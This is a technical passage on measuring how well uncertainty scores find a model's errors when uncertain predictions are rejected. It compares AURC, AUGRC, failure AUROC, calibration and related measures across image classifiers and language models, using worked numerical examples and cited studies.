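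By their assessment, AURC fails the second and third requirements, and failure AUROC fails the first, second and fifth. AUGRC meets all five, as they designed it to. The second requirement is the hardest to dispute. In a toy example with 20 predictions, they construct a score that has a better AURC than another despite a worse failure AUROC and a less accurate classifier. They find a similar fault in another measure, F1-AUC. For a perfect ranking, it gets worse as accuracy rises above about 56%, going from about 0.71 at 56% accuracy to 0.65 at 90%.

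They then compared AURC and AUGRC on 13 uncertainty scores and six image datasets. The top three scores differed between the two measures on five of the six datasets. Rankings were stable when they resampled the test images 500 times, so the differences come from the measures, not chance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a score called DG-Res rose from eighth place under AURC to third under AUGRC. The entropy of the average probabilities over many dropout runs fell from fifth to seventh. DG-Res had higher accuracy and a higher failure AUROC, but a few very confident errors gave it a worse AURC. The classifier made 446 errors, and four of them produced the first four peaks in its risk curve. The photographs behind such errors were ambiguous or had the wrong label, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the labels.

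Some of the 13 scores come with differently trained classifiers, so these rankings mix the quality of the predictions with the quality of the scores. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) report results without this problem in *ECUASn*. They asked the language model Qwen3.5 9B 455 trivia questions and scored its answers in two ways. One score used the probability of the generated answer, and the other used the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct. The error rate was 25.1% for both, which suggests that both scores ranked the same answers. The first score had the better failure AUROC (0.923 against 0.889) and would also have the better AUGRC, but the second had the better AURC (0.061 against 0.070).

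### Two scores that change places

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and two scores rank those cases. Score A puts 40 errors in its top 50 cases and spreads the other 60 evenly over the remaining 950. Score B spreads all 100 errors evenly over its top 300 cases and has none below that.

If the user rejects 50 cases, D is 80% for A and 33% for B. Failure AUROC is the fraction of the 90,000 pairs of an error and a correct prediction in which the error ranks higher. For A, each of the 40 errors in the top group ranks above the 890 correct predictions below that group and, on average, half of the 10 within it. Each of the other 60 errors ranks above 445 correct predictions on average. A's failure AUROC is therefore (40 × 895 + 60 × 445)/90,000, or 0.69. For B, each error ranks above the 700 correct predictions below the top 300 and, on average, half of the 200 within it, so its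 failure AUROC is 100 × 800/90,000, or 0.89.

| Measure | Score A | Score B | Better score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D at a rejection rate of 5% | 80% | 33% | A |
| D at 10% | 43% | 33% | A |
| D at 20% | 25% | 33% | B |
| D at 30% | 19% | 33% | B |
| Rejection quality at 5% | 36 | 4.5 | A |
| AUPR-E | 0.43 | 0.33 | A |
| Failure AUROC | 0.69 | 0.89 | B |
| PRR, original version | 0.39 | 0.78 | B |
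| PRR, retained version | 0.38 | 0.88 | B |
| AURC (lower is better) | 6.4% | 1.7% | B |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 3.3% | 1.5% | B |
| AUGRC up to a rejection rate of 10% | 6.9% | 8.3% | A |

The curves of D cross at a rejection rate of about 14%. A user who can review 5% of cases would catch 40 errors with A and about 17 with B, so choosing B for its failure AUROC would be a mistake. A user who can review 30% would catch all 100 errors with B but only about 56 with A.

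Failure AUROC favours B because it covers the whole ranking, most of which lies beyond the first user's budget. A's strong top 50 raises its score only slightly, and the 60 errors scattered among the other cases lower it. AUPR-E favours A because it gives the top of the ranking more weight, but it isn't a safe substitute for D, since it would still favour A for the user who can review 30%. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting AUGRC to a relevant range of rates when the others don't matter. With this restriction, shown in the last row, AUGRC orders A and B as D does at 5%.

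In extreme cases, failure AUROC does not indicate what D is at a low rejection rate. A score that ranks 50 errors at the top and the other 50 at the bottom has a D of 100% at a rejection rate of 5%, but its failure AUROC is 0.5, the same as random scores. If a score instead ranks 50 correct predictions first and then all 100 errors, D at 5% is zero and failure AUROC is 0.94. Real scores are rarely this extreme, but a small group of unusual inputs that the model classifies correctly could produce something like the second case.

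If the rejection rate isn't known yet, a whole-curve measure is a reasonable way to screen many scores. Once the rate is known, the choice between them should depend on D at that rate.

### Calibration is a separate property

An uncertainty score is calibrated if its values match the error rates, so that 20% of the predictions with an uncertainty of 20% are wrong. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, the evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by score, finds the gap between the average uncertainty and the error rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

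Calibration depends on the score's values, while D depends only on their order, so a score can do well on one and badly on the other. In the 1,000-case example, a score that gives every prediction an uncertainty of 10% has a calibration error of zero, but it doesn't rank the predictions, so D is 10% on average. If score A gives its top 50 cases an uncertainty of 20% and the others 10%, the true error rates are 80% and 6.3%. The calibration error is then 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 3.7, or about 6.5 points, but D at a rejection rate of 5% is still 80%.

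Calibration error can also be low just because a label is rare. In *MADE*, a model chooses from 1,154 labels for each report about a medical device, and most labels are rare. For many of these labels, calibration error was below 1% even though the model often missed them. A model that almost never predicts a rare label is still right about that label on nearly every report, which leaves little room for a gap between its confidence and its accuracy. *MADE* therefore calculates calibration error only on the reports to which a label applies.

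If a score is calibrated, the user can estimate D without knowing any right answers, by averaging the uncertainty of the rejected cases. With the badly calibrated version of score A, this estimate would be 20%, but D is 80%.

### Should a measure reward calibrated scores?

Estienne and colleagues regard it as "a major flaw" that AURC stays the same when someone distorts a score's values without changing their order. The same objection would apply to D and failure AUROC. A score that ranks cases perfectly but always understates the risk can mislead people who read it as a probability of error and decide for themselves whether to accept a prediction.

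Their alternative is a family of measures called ECUAS, short for "expected cost for uncertainty-augmented systems". It starts from a user for whom an accepted error costs 1, an accepted right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs γ. The user rejects a prediction when its uncertainty u is greater than γ. Because different users have different values of γ, ECUAS averages the cost over all of them, with weights proportional to γ to the power n − 1. A lower n gives more weight to users for whom rejection is cheap. When the number of possible answers is very large, the cost of one prediction is:

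| n | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | u | u − ln u |
| 1 | u² | 1 + (1 − u)² |

With n = 0, the penalty for a wrong prediction is 1.2 if its uncertainty is 50%, 4.6 if its uncertainty is 1%, and infinite if its uncertainty is zero. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when accepting an error could do serious harm. With n = 1, ECUAS is the error rate plus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the uncertainty and the outcome (1 for wrong, 0 for right). As n grows large, ECUAS approaches the error rate, which doesn't depend on the uncertainty scores.

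All members of the family are "proper scoring rules", meaning the expected penalty is lowest when the system reports the true probabilities. In the two-score example, giving A's groups the badly calibrated values of 20% and 10% instead of the true 80% and 6.3% raises ECUAS with n = 1 from 0.164 to 0.184 but doesn't change D.

Estienne and colleagues tested this on classifiers of speech, text and images, before and after recalibrating their probabilities. For one image classifier on CIFAR-10, recalibration reduced the calibration error from 5.0 to 1.3 points. ECUAS with n = 0 fell from 0.31 to 0.18, where 1 is the score of a system that always outputs the overall frequency of each category. AURC got slightly worse, rising from 0.0075 to 0.0081. For a news classifier, ECUAS with n = 0 was 1.005 before recalibration, so for a user who takes the probabilities literally, the system was slightly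 worse than one that ignores its input.

They also tested language models on the 455 trivia questions, checking the answers by hand because the automatic marking was often wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the model's stated confidence and the probability of its answer had almost the same AURC (0.024 and 0.025). But ECUAS with n = 0 was much worse for the stated confidence (0.46) than for the answer's probability (0.27).

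However, the choice of n can change which score does better. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probability of the answer was better than the probability of "true" with n = 0 (0.21 against 0.45) but slightly worse with n = 1 (0.121 against 0.117). The error rate was 6.4%, so these figures depend on only about 29 errors. The ranking also reverses in the two-score example, which has no sampling noise. If A and B both give the true error rates as their values, B is better with n = 0 (0.21 against 0.27), and A is very slightly better with n = 1 (0.164 against 0.167). ECUAS doesn't require a fixed rejection cost, but choosing n still means deciding which users matter most.

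Traub and colleagues, by contrast, object that scoring rules such as the Brier score mix calibration with ranking, so an uncertainty score can get a worse result than another that ranks errors equally well. This is a strong objection for someone who only wants to choose cases for review, because a reviewer with time for 50 cases will take the 50 most uncertain, whether their scores run from 0.8 to 0.9 or from 0.08 to 0.09. In their discussion of limitations, Estienne and colleagues concede that their measures "may not be appropriate" for users who set the threshold from data and don't need to interpret the scores.

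Such users can also calibrate the score later if they have enough labelled cases, by fitting a strictly increasing curve that converts each score into an error rate. D stays the same at every rejection rate because the order doesn't change. Recalibrating the classifier's own probabilities, however, can change the order. Suppose one case has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The second is more uncertain by top-class uncertainty. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the power is 2, the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, and the first case is now more uncertain. With three or more categories, the evaluator should therefore measure D again after recalibrating.

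## Can the ratio compare different models, datasets or groups?

Comparing D between two models is harder than comparing it between two scores on the same model, because D depends on how often each model is wrong. Suppose a score separates errors from correct predictions equally well on two models, flagging 50% of the errors and 10% of the correct predictions on each. If the first model is wrong 20% of the time, the user rejects 100 errors and 80 correct predictions out of every 1,000 cases, so D is 56%. If the second model is wrong 5% of the time, the user rejects 25 errors and 95 correct predictions, so D is 21%.

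### Dependence on the base error rate

Write h for the error capture rate and f for the share of correct predictions that the user rejects. Then:

- D = eh/[eh + (1 − e)f]
- D/(1 − D) = [e/(1 − e)] × (h/f)

The second line is the earlier formula for rejection quality, which equals h/f and is 5 in both cases above. When h/f stays the same, D rises with e. Lift falls as e rises, from 4.2 at a base error rate of 5% to 2.8 at 20%. A more accurate model can therefore look worse on D but better on lift.

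Rejecting the same share of cases from both models doesn't solve this. Suppose the scores of errors and of correct predictions follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that failure AUROC is 0.85. With 10% of cases rejected, the results are:

| | e = 20% | e = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | 72% | 26% |
| Lift | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Share of the distance from random to oracle rejection | 66% | 47% |
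| Silent failures per 1,000 cases | 128 | 24 |

The first model does better on two of these measures and the second on the other two, although their uncertainty scores separate errors equally well. The second is usually the better choice because it leaves far fewer silent failures.

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives a more extreme example. One stock-market model is right 95% of the time but has the same confidence in every prediction. Another is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is always 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong. The second model's confidence perfectly separates its correct predictions from its errors, yet its lift can't exceed 1.67 because its base error rate is 60%. Its AURC is also much worse, about 0.23 against the first model's 0.05. An investor who can skip most trades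 would still prefer the second model, because the predictions it makes with 0.6 confidence are all correct.

### Ways to make comparisons fair

The cleanest remedy is to compare different scores on the same model. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared five scores on one frozen image classifier, which made 708 errors on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It set each score's threshold on separate data to keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%. Entropy rejected 1,518 images, and the reported error rates imply that 534 of them were misclassified, so D was 35%. A score that combined entropy, top-class probability and distance from the training data rejected 1,939 images and caught 530 errors, so D was 27%. Although the rejection rates differed, entropy was better at these thresholds because it caught slightly more errors with 421 fewer rejections.

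A result like this may not carry over to another model. *B-CARE* (2026) compared 14 scores for finding errors in stance detection, the task of judging whether a text supports or opposes something. It used four datasets and three language models. Its own new score had the highest failure AUROC in 5 of the 12 combinations, but on the COVID dataset top-class probability and entropy beat it with all three models.

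If the models have to differ, an evaluator can recalculate D at a common base error rate by putting each model's h and f into the formula above. At a rate of 10%, both models in the opening example would have a D of 36%. This is useful for comparing separation, but it describes an imaginary test set. It also assumes that h and f wouldn't change with the model's error rate, but the errors a better model still makes may be harder to detect.

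Another approach measures where a score's performance falls between random and oracle rejection. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) does this for the whole curve with normalised AURC, which is 0 for the oracle and 1 for random rejection. Such measures adjust for the best result the oracle can achieve, but they don't remove every effect of the base error rate, as the 66% and 47% in the table show.

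The oracle can also be impossible to match. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* attributes the gap between real scores and the oracle to five causes, only one of which is poor ranking. The others are unpredictable labels, a model too simple for the task, a limited sample size, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and changes in the data. Suppose 20% of cases are unpredictable coin tosses, and the model gets all the others right. The base error rate is then 10%. A score that ranks the coin tosses first is as good as possible, but at a rejection rate of 10% its D is only 50%. That is 44% of the distance to the oracle, whose ranking uses the outcomes of the tosses.

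The simplest and most useful remedy is to report e and r beside D. Readers can then calculate h and f, and use those to calculate any of the adjusted figures. They can also work out the silent failures, which matter most when choosing a whole system at a given rejection rate.

### Do more accurate models rank their errors better?

Galil and colleagues tested 523 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using top-class probability as the score. Within a family of similar networks, accuracy and failure AUROC were usually strongly correlated, but the direction depended on the family. Larger and more accurate networks had higher failure AUROC in the DLA family and lower failure AUROC in the XCiT family. Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, almost always improved failure AUROC compared with training the same architecture without it.

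EfficientNet-V2-XL, a very accurate network, produced one of the worst rankings. No matter how many predictions the user rejected, at least 5% of the remaining ones were wrong. Cattelan and Silva showed that the problem was how top-class probability summarised the network's output. They took the raw outputs before the softmax, subtracted their mean, divided them by a measure of their overall size and used the largest result as the confidence score. This cut normalised AURC from 0.44 to 0.17 without retraining. The user could then reach a 2% error rate while keeping 55% of predictions.

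This correction or a similar one clearly helped 58 of the 84 ImageNet classifiers they tested. Afterwards, accuracy almost completely determined a model's AURC, partly because AURC falls when a model makes fewer errors even if its ranking is no better. Normalised AURC also tended to be lower for the more accurate models, which is better evidence that their ranking is better too. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* suggests this is because training that brings a model's probabilities closer to the true ones improves its predictions and also tends to improve the ranking by top-class probability.

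A more accurate model can have a much lower D even when it ranks its errors better. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer, a newer kind of image model, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The transformer had an error rate of 8.4%, compared with 24.9% for the convolutional network, and a slightly higher failure AUROC, 0.903 compared with 0.874. If the scores followed bell curves as in the example above, D at a rejection rate of 10% would be about 50% for the transformer and 84% for the convolutional network.

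They also found that rounding can distort such comparisons. On CIFAR-10, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded the transformer's top probability to exactly 1 for 82% of images, so those images could not be ranked against each other. The transformer's failure AUROC was 0.859, below the convolutional network's 0.937. With 64-bit arithmetic it rose to 0.949, which put the transformer ahead. D at a 10% rejection rate would hardly change, because the tied predictions are all at the confident end of the ranking.

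### Uncertainty methods that change the classifier

Many uncertainty methods change the predictions as well as the scores. Jaeger and colleagues point out that each such method in effect creates its own test set, because it changes which errors there are to detect.

A method can improve its D by making the classifier worse. In the 1,000-case example with 100 errors, rejecting 50 cases gave a D of 50% and left 75 silent failures. Suppose a new training method keeps all 100 errors, adds 50 obvious ones and ranks those 50 as most uncertain. Rejecting 50 cases now gives a D of 100%, and lift rises from 5 to 6.7. But the user is worse off, because silent failures have risen from 75 to 100.

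A milder version of this happened with ConfidNet, which adds a second network that learns to predict how much probability the classifier gives to the right category. On CIFAR-100, Jaeger and colleagues found that ConfidNet had a higher failure AUROC than top-class probability averaged over dropout runs (0.889 against 0.875). But ConfidNet's classifier also had a higher error rate, 26.7% against 24.5%. Dropout had the better AURC, which reflects both the ranking of errors and the error rate (0.067 against 0.073, where lower is better). The original ConfidNet paper had reported better results than dropout because it compared only how well the methods ranked errors.

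Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend AURC as the main measure. They keep the network architecture and training procedure the same as far as possible, so that the remaining differences in accuracy come from the uncertainty method. Their benchmark brought together scores from four research fields that had rarely been compared. None of the newer methods consistently beat top-class probability, with or without dropout, across six image datasets and several kinds of changed data. The later objections that led to AUGRC apply to their choice of AURC, but the reasons for counting the classifier's errors apply to both measures.

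Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, take a stricter view: anyone comparing scores should freeze the classifier. This is the right design for finding the best score, while the approach of Jaeger and colleagues is better for finding the best complete system. An evaluator can do both by testing three combinations:

1. the original classifier with top-class probability
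2. the new classifier with its own top-class probability
3. the new classifier with the new uncertainty score

Retraining accounts for the difference between the first two, and the new score accounts for the difference between the last two. The second combination is easy to forget but can be the best. Cattelan and Silva cite Feng and colleagues (2023), who studied methods that train a classifier together with an extra output for rejecting cases. For some leading methods, ignoring that output after training and using top-class probability instead gave better results.

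For ensembles and dropout, the second combination should use the top-class probability of the averaged prediction, so that only the score changes between the last two steps.

### New data and a fixed threshold

When a model meets data unlike its training data, e usually rises. A fixed threshold lets r change too, and D can move in either direction. This table starts with the opening example at a base error rate of 5% and shows three ways in which the data might change:

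| | e | Errors rejected (h) | Correct predictions rejected (f) | r | D | Lift | Silent failures per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | 5% | 50% | 10% | 12% | 21% | 4.2 | 25 |
| More errors, same separation | 20% | 50% | 10% | 18% | 56% | 2.8 | 100 |
| More errors, many of them confident | 20% | 25% | 10% | 13% | 38% | 1.9 | 150 |
| More errors, higher uncertainty on everything | 20% | 80% | 40% | 48% | 33% | 1.7 | 40 |

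D rises in all three cases. In the third row, it nearly doubles although the score catches a much smaller share of the errors and silent failures increase sixfold. A team that monitors only D could mistake this for an improvement. In the last row, the threshold catches most of the errors, but reviewers have four times as many cases to check.

A rising D can be misleading, as Jaeger and colleagues' results show. They trained a classifier on photographs of broad categories and tested it on subtypes missing from the training data. Its error rate rose from 7.3% to 36.4%, and failure AUROC fell from 0.938 to 0.780. Under the bell-curve assumption, D at a fixed 10% rejection rate would rise from about 52% to 80%, while lift would fall from about 7 to 2. D also rose and lift fell for some scores in Khallaf and Sharoff's encyclopedia tests.

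Thresholds with a statistical guarantee have the same weakness. Jaeger and colleagues used ordinary CIFAR-100 images to set thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 15%. The limit held on new images of the same kind but began to fail when the images were corrupted, for example by noise or blur.

Cattelan and Silva measured how many predictions a user would have to reject to undo the damage. Their classifier, a ResNet-50, was 80.8% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They tested it on mildly corrupted versions, at the second of five levels of severity, and on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected by the original procedure. The table shows the rejection rate that brought accuracy back to 80.8%, and the D and lift that follow from it:

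| Test images and score | e | r | D | Lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupted, top-class probability | 41.1% | 47.7% | 65% | 1.6 |
| Corrupted, corrected score | 41.1% | 41.4% | 72% | 1.8 |
| ImageNetV2, top-class probability | 30.2% | 23.8% | 66% | 2.2 |
| ImageNetV2, corrected score | 30.2% | 21.3% | 71% | 2.3 |

The values of D for corrupted images are approximate because the published figures are averages over 15 kinds of corruption. The corrected score, which is based on rescaled raw outputs, was tuned only on ordinary images, but it still avoided about 6 rejections per 100 corrupted images. Even with this score, the user had to reject about two-fifths of the corrupted images to restore the original accuracy. Finding the right rejection rate also required labels for the corrupted images, which a user with a threshold fixed in advance may not have.

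### Unfamiliar inputs are not the same as errors

If new data cause more errors, rejecting unfamiliar inputs might seem to be enough. Liang and colleagues explain why it isn't by distinguishing three sources of error:

- ordinary inputs that the model misclassifies
- inputs from categories the model doesn't know, which it always misclassifies
- unusual inputs from known categories, which it may or may not misclassify

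A detector of unknown categories can be perfect and still miss every error from the other two sources.

A detector of unusual inputs can also catch fewer errors than an ordinary uncertainty score. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images come from a new camera, and the model gets 40 of these wrong, along with 60 of the other 800. A perfect detector of the new camera would reject those 200 images, with a D of 20%, and leave 60 silent failures. At the same rejection rate, the uncertainty score in the original 1,000-case example had a D of 30% and left 40 silent failures.

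Jaeger and colleagues found this kind of contrast for the Mahalanobis distance, calculated from a vision transformer's internal representation. When they tested a CIFAR-100 classifier on images from CIFAR-10, whose categories they treated as new, the distance had a failure AUROC of 0.943, against 0.919 for top-class probability. But when they trained a classifier on CIFAR-100's broader categories and tested it on unseen subtypes, the distance had a failure AUROC of 0.576, barely better than chance, while top-class probability had 0.818. A score that works well for unknown categories therefore needs a separate test on the model's errors within known ones.

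### Groups whose errors go undetected

A good overall D can also hide a group of people or cases for whom rejection works badly. In this example, a model is much less accurate on a minority that makes up 10% of cases:

| | Cases | Errors | Rejected | Errors among rejected | D | Lift | Accuracy before and after rejection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 900 | 60 | 122 | 40 | 33% | 4.9 | 93.3% → 97.4% |
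| Minority | 100 | 60 | 38 | 20 | 53% | 0.9 | 40.0% → 35.5% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 120 | 160 | 60 | 37.5% | 3.1 | 88.0% → 92.9% |

Overall, the score finds errors at three times the random rate. Within the minority, it does slightly worse than random, so the accuracy of the remaining predictions falls. Comparing D between the groups would be misleading, because D is higher for the minority only because the model is wrong so often on that group. The minority's D is still below the group's base error rate of 60%.

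*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five datasets in which models rely on misleading clues, and found this pattern in real data. In one set of chest X-rays, for example, many patients with fluid around the lungs already had a chest tube. A model can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one, who are most likely to need a diagnosis.

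Rejecting uncertain predictions raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but the results for the worst group varied:

- On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst group fell as the user rejected more.
- On three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some rejection rates and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when the user rejected half of all cases. But accuracy for the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

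On MultiNLI, rejection cut the error rate by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three quarters in the next-worst group. Dropout gave similar results to top-class probability.

Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. Rejection removes the cases with margins nearest zero. If a group's margins follow a bell curve centred above zero, the model is right more than half the time, and rejection raises accuracy. If the centre is below zero, confident errors outnumber confident correct predictions, and rejection lowers accuracy. The figures in the table come from two such curves, one centred well above zero and the other slightly below. Real margins are often lopsided, which may be why some measured accuracy curves rise and then fall.

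They also compared the real score with a reference that ignores group membership. The reference accepts the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions as the real score, but picks them at random. In the example above, it would reject half of each group's errors and about 11% of its correct predictions, and accuracy for the minority would rise to 54% instead of falling to 35.5%. On the real datasets, the scores did substantially worse than this reference for the worst group.

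The most successful remedy they tested was to improve the classifier, rather than the score, with a training method called group DRO. This method minimises the average loss on whichever group the model currently performs worst on. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups, and rejection then improved accuracy on the worst group in all five datasets. The method needs group labels during training, which aren't always available.

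Rejecting uncertain cases can also affect a model's predicted categories differently, as it can with groups. In *Precision and Recall Reject Curves*, Fischer and Wollstadt (2023) classified 147 adrenal tumours, about 30% of them malignant. At high rejection rates, overall accuracy on the remaining cases rose, but precision and recall for one class fell.

Evaluators should therefore report e, r, D, lift and error capture for each important group. This takes a lot of data. Telling a D of 20% from a base error rate of 10% requires 78 rejections. If a group makes up 10% of the test set and the user rejects 5% of its cases, getting 78 rejections from that group takes a test set of about 15,600 cases.

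## How is the ratio measured when a language model writes or withholds an answer?

A classifier picks from a fixed list of categories, so its predictions are easy to mark, but a language model can word the same answer in many ways. The evaluator has to decide how to calculate an uncertainty score from the text and how to tell whether an answer is right. The model can also decline to answer, which leaves no prediction to mark. The definition of D doesn't change, but both the scores and the right-or-wrong labels take more work, and mistakes in either can make D misleading.

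### Scores for written answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter works like a classifier's top-class probability. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested this score on 14 chat models and five sets of questions. The probabilities were usually too high. More accurate models were no better calibrated, but their failure AUROC was higher, rising from 0.52 for the weakest model, Falcon 7B, to 0.86 for the strongest, GPT-4 Turbo.

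As with image classifiers, the model with the higher failure AUROC can have the lower D. GPT-4 Turbo had a higher failure AUROC than Llama 3 8B, which scored 0.71, but it was wrong on only 13% of questions, compared with 41% for Llama 3 8B. Under the same bell-curve assumption, D at a rejection rate of 10% would be about 58% for GPT-4 Turbo and 74% for Llama 3 8B. Lift would be about 4.3 for GPT-4 Turbo and 1.8 for Llama 3 8B.

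When Plaut and colleagues couldn't find an answer in a reply, they marked it wrong and set its probability to zero. Such replies therefore rank as the most uncertain, and all count as detected errors. They made up only 0.3% of the total, but at a low rejection rate, such as 1%, they would be about a quarter of the rejected cases. Most came from weaker models. Evaluators should count unreadable replies separately, since a simple format check would find them without an uncertainty score.

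For longer answers, the simplest score is the product of the token probabilities, which shrinks as the answer grows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer scores 0.59 and a 20-token answer scores 0.12. Perplexity avoids this by averaging the log probabilities, so both answers get the same value.

Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is, or to look for signs of doubt in what it writes. If a model reports 95% confidence on most questions, the score can't rank those questions against each other, although overstated confidence alone doesn't lower D. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) counted hedge words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" in answers from Llama 2 models. For the versions trained on human feedback, the count had an average failure AUROC of 0.53, barely better than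 chance. The count was more useful for identifying questions that have no answer, detecting about half of them.

The remaining common approach is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. This works even when the provider doesn't reveal the model's probabilities, but every extra sample costs money.

### Ten samples of one answer

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when the Suez Canal opened. It says 1869 six times, 1859 three times and 1867 once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is:

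−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

Ten identical answers would give zero, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or 2.30. The most common answer, 1869, is right, so rejecting this question would lower D.

Before counting, the evaluator has to group answers that mean the same thing. If the model worded the six answers of 1869 in three ways, twice each, counting each wording as a separate answer would raise the entropy to 1.56. Grouping is easy for numbers and multiple-choice letters. For sentences, a method called semantic entropy uses another language model to check whether two answers imply each other, and groups them if they do.

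The evaluator must also mark the answer that the user would receive. If the system returns the most common of the ten answers, the evaluator should mark that one. If it returns a single answer and uses the other samples only to measure disagreement, the user might receive 1859. Any competing score should rank the same returned answers.

The number of samples limits what the score can detect. If a model gives its most common answer 80% of the time, five samples will all agree on that answer 33% of the time, and ten samples 11% of the time. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, taking more samples will not reveal the error.

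### An experiment with five samples

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, published enough counts to calculate D directly. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, all since superseded, on 130 prompts:

- 50 school maths problems from GSM8K
- 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU
- 30 instructions with a rule to follow, such as writing a sentence about the weather without digits

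Each model answered each prompt five times, and the most common answer counted as its prediction. This gave 520 predictions, 101 of them wrong.

Of the 99 predictions on which the five samples disagreed at all, 61 were wrong. Rejecting all 99 gives r = 19%, D = 62% and e = 19%, so lift is 3.2 and error capture is 60%. Under random rejection, D would have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so the observed D is almost 12 standard deviations above chance. The 95% Wilson interval for D is 52% to 71%, but it should be somewhat wider because the four models answered the same prompts.

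The other 40 errors were silent failures in which all five samples agreed on the same wrong answer. The reported accuracy at a higher threshold also makes it possible to split the 99 unstable predictions:

| Samples that agreed | Predictions | Errors | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| Four | 69 | about 37 | about 54% |
| Three or fewer | 30 | about 24 | about 79% |

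A single sample that disagreed was therefore a strong sign of an error. A user who could reject only 6% of predictions would use the bottom row and get a D of about 79%.

With five samples, the lowest entropy above zero is 0.5004, from a 4–1 split. No prediction can fall between zero and that value, so moving the threshold within that range changes nothing. This arithmetic explains why Arana and colleagues found the same coverage and accuracy for every threshold up to 0.5, so the finding doesn't support their suggestion that users don't need to tune the threshold carefully. The gap also prevents users from choosing a rejection rate between 6% and 19% without breaking ties at random.

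The rule-following prompts also make the score look better than it would in ordinary use. For these prompts, the program recorded only whether each sample obeyed the rule, then measured disagreement among those passes and fails. The score therefore came from the same check as the right-or-wrong labels, and a user who had that check could reject every output that failed it. These prompts produced 30 of the 101 errors. Even if the score caught all 30 and rejected no correct predictions on those prompts, it still caught 31 errors in 69 rejections on the maths and multiple-choice questions. D on those questions was therefore at least 45%, against a base error rate of 18%.

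They also compared their score with semantic entropy and found almost no difference. But on these tasks their version of semantic entropy grouped answers by exact match, much as their own score did, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether grouping by meaning helps.

For free-text answers, D can be calculated from the accuracies that Tomani and colleagues report. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a Llama 2 model trained on human feedback was 84.4% accurate. Rejecting the 5% of answers with the highest semantic entropy raised accuracy to 86.0%, and rejecting 25% raised it to 92.6%. D was therefore about 46% when 5% of answers were rejected and 40% when 25% were, against a base error rate of 15.6%. Many of the answers rejected after the first 5% were therefore also wrong.

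### When the grader makes mistakes

All these figures assume that the labels are right. People rarely mark thousands of written answers by hand. Usually a program compares each answer with a reference answer, or another language model judges it. Suppose the grader marks right answers wrong at a rate a and wrong answers right at a rate b, and these mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score. The observed values are then:

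- observed D = D(1 − b) + (1 − D)a
- observed e = e(1 − b) + (1 − e)a

Subtracting one from the other gives:

observed excess = (D − e)(1 − a − b)

In the 1,000-case example with 50 rejections, D is 50% and e is 10%. If a and b are both 5%, the grader's two kinds of mistake cancel out among the rejected cases, so observed D stays at 50%. But among all cases, right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so observed e rises to 14%. Lift falls from 5 to about 3.6, and the excess falls from 40 points to 36.

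The same grader lowers lift much more when the model is accurate. With a D of 50% and a base error rate of 2%, it would cut lift from 25 to about 7. Most of the "errors" in the test set would be right answers that the grader had marked wrong.

An evaluator who knows a and b can undo the effect:

D = (observed D − a)/(1 − a − b)

The same formula works for e. Estimating a and b requires a sample of hand-marked answers. When e is low, the sample must include many right answers, because that is when a small error in a matters most.

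Independent grading mistakes can hide a useful score, but they can't create lift on average. They shrink every excess by the same factor, so the better of two scores stays ahead. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for failure AUROC, which moves towards 0.5 but keeps the scores in the same order. In the 1,000-case example, failure AUROC would fall from 0.78 to about 0.69.

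### How answer length can create false lift

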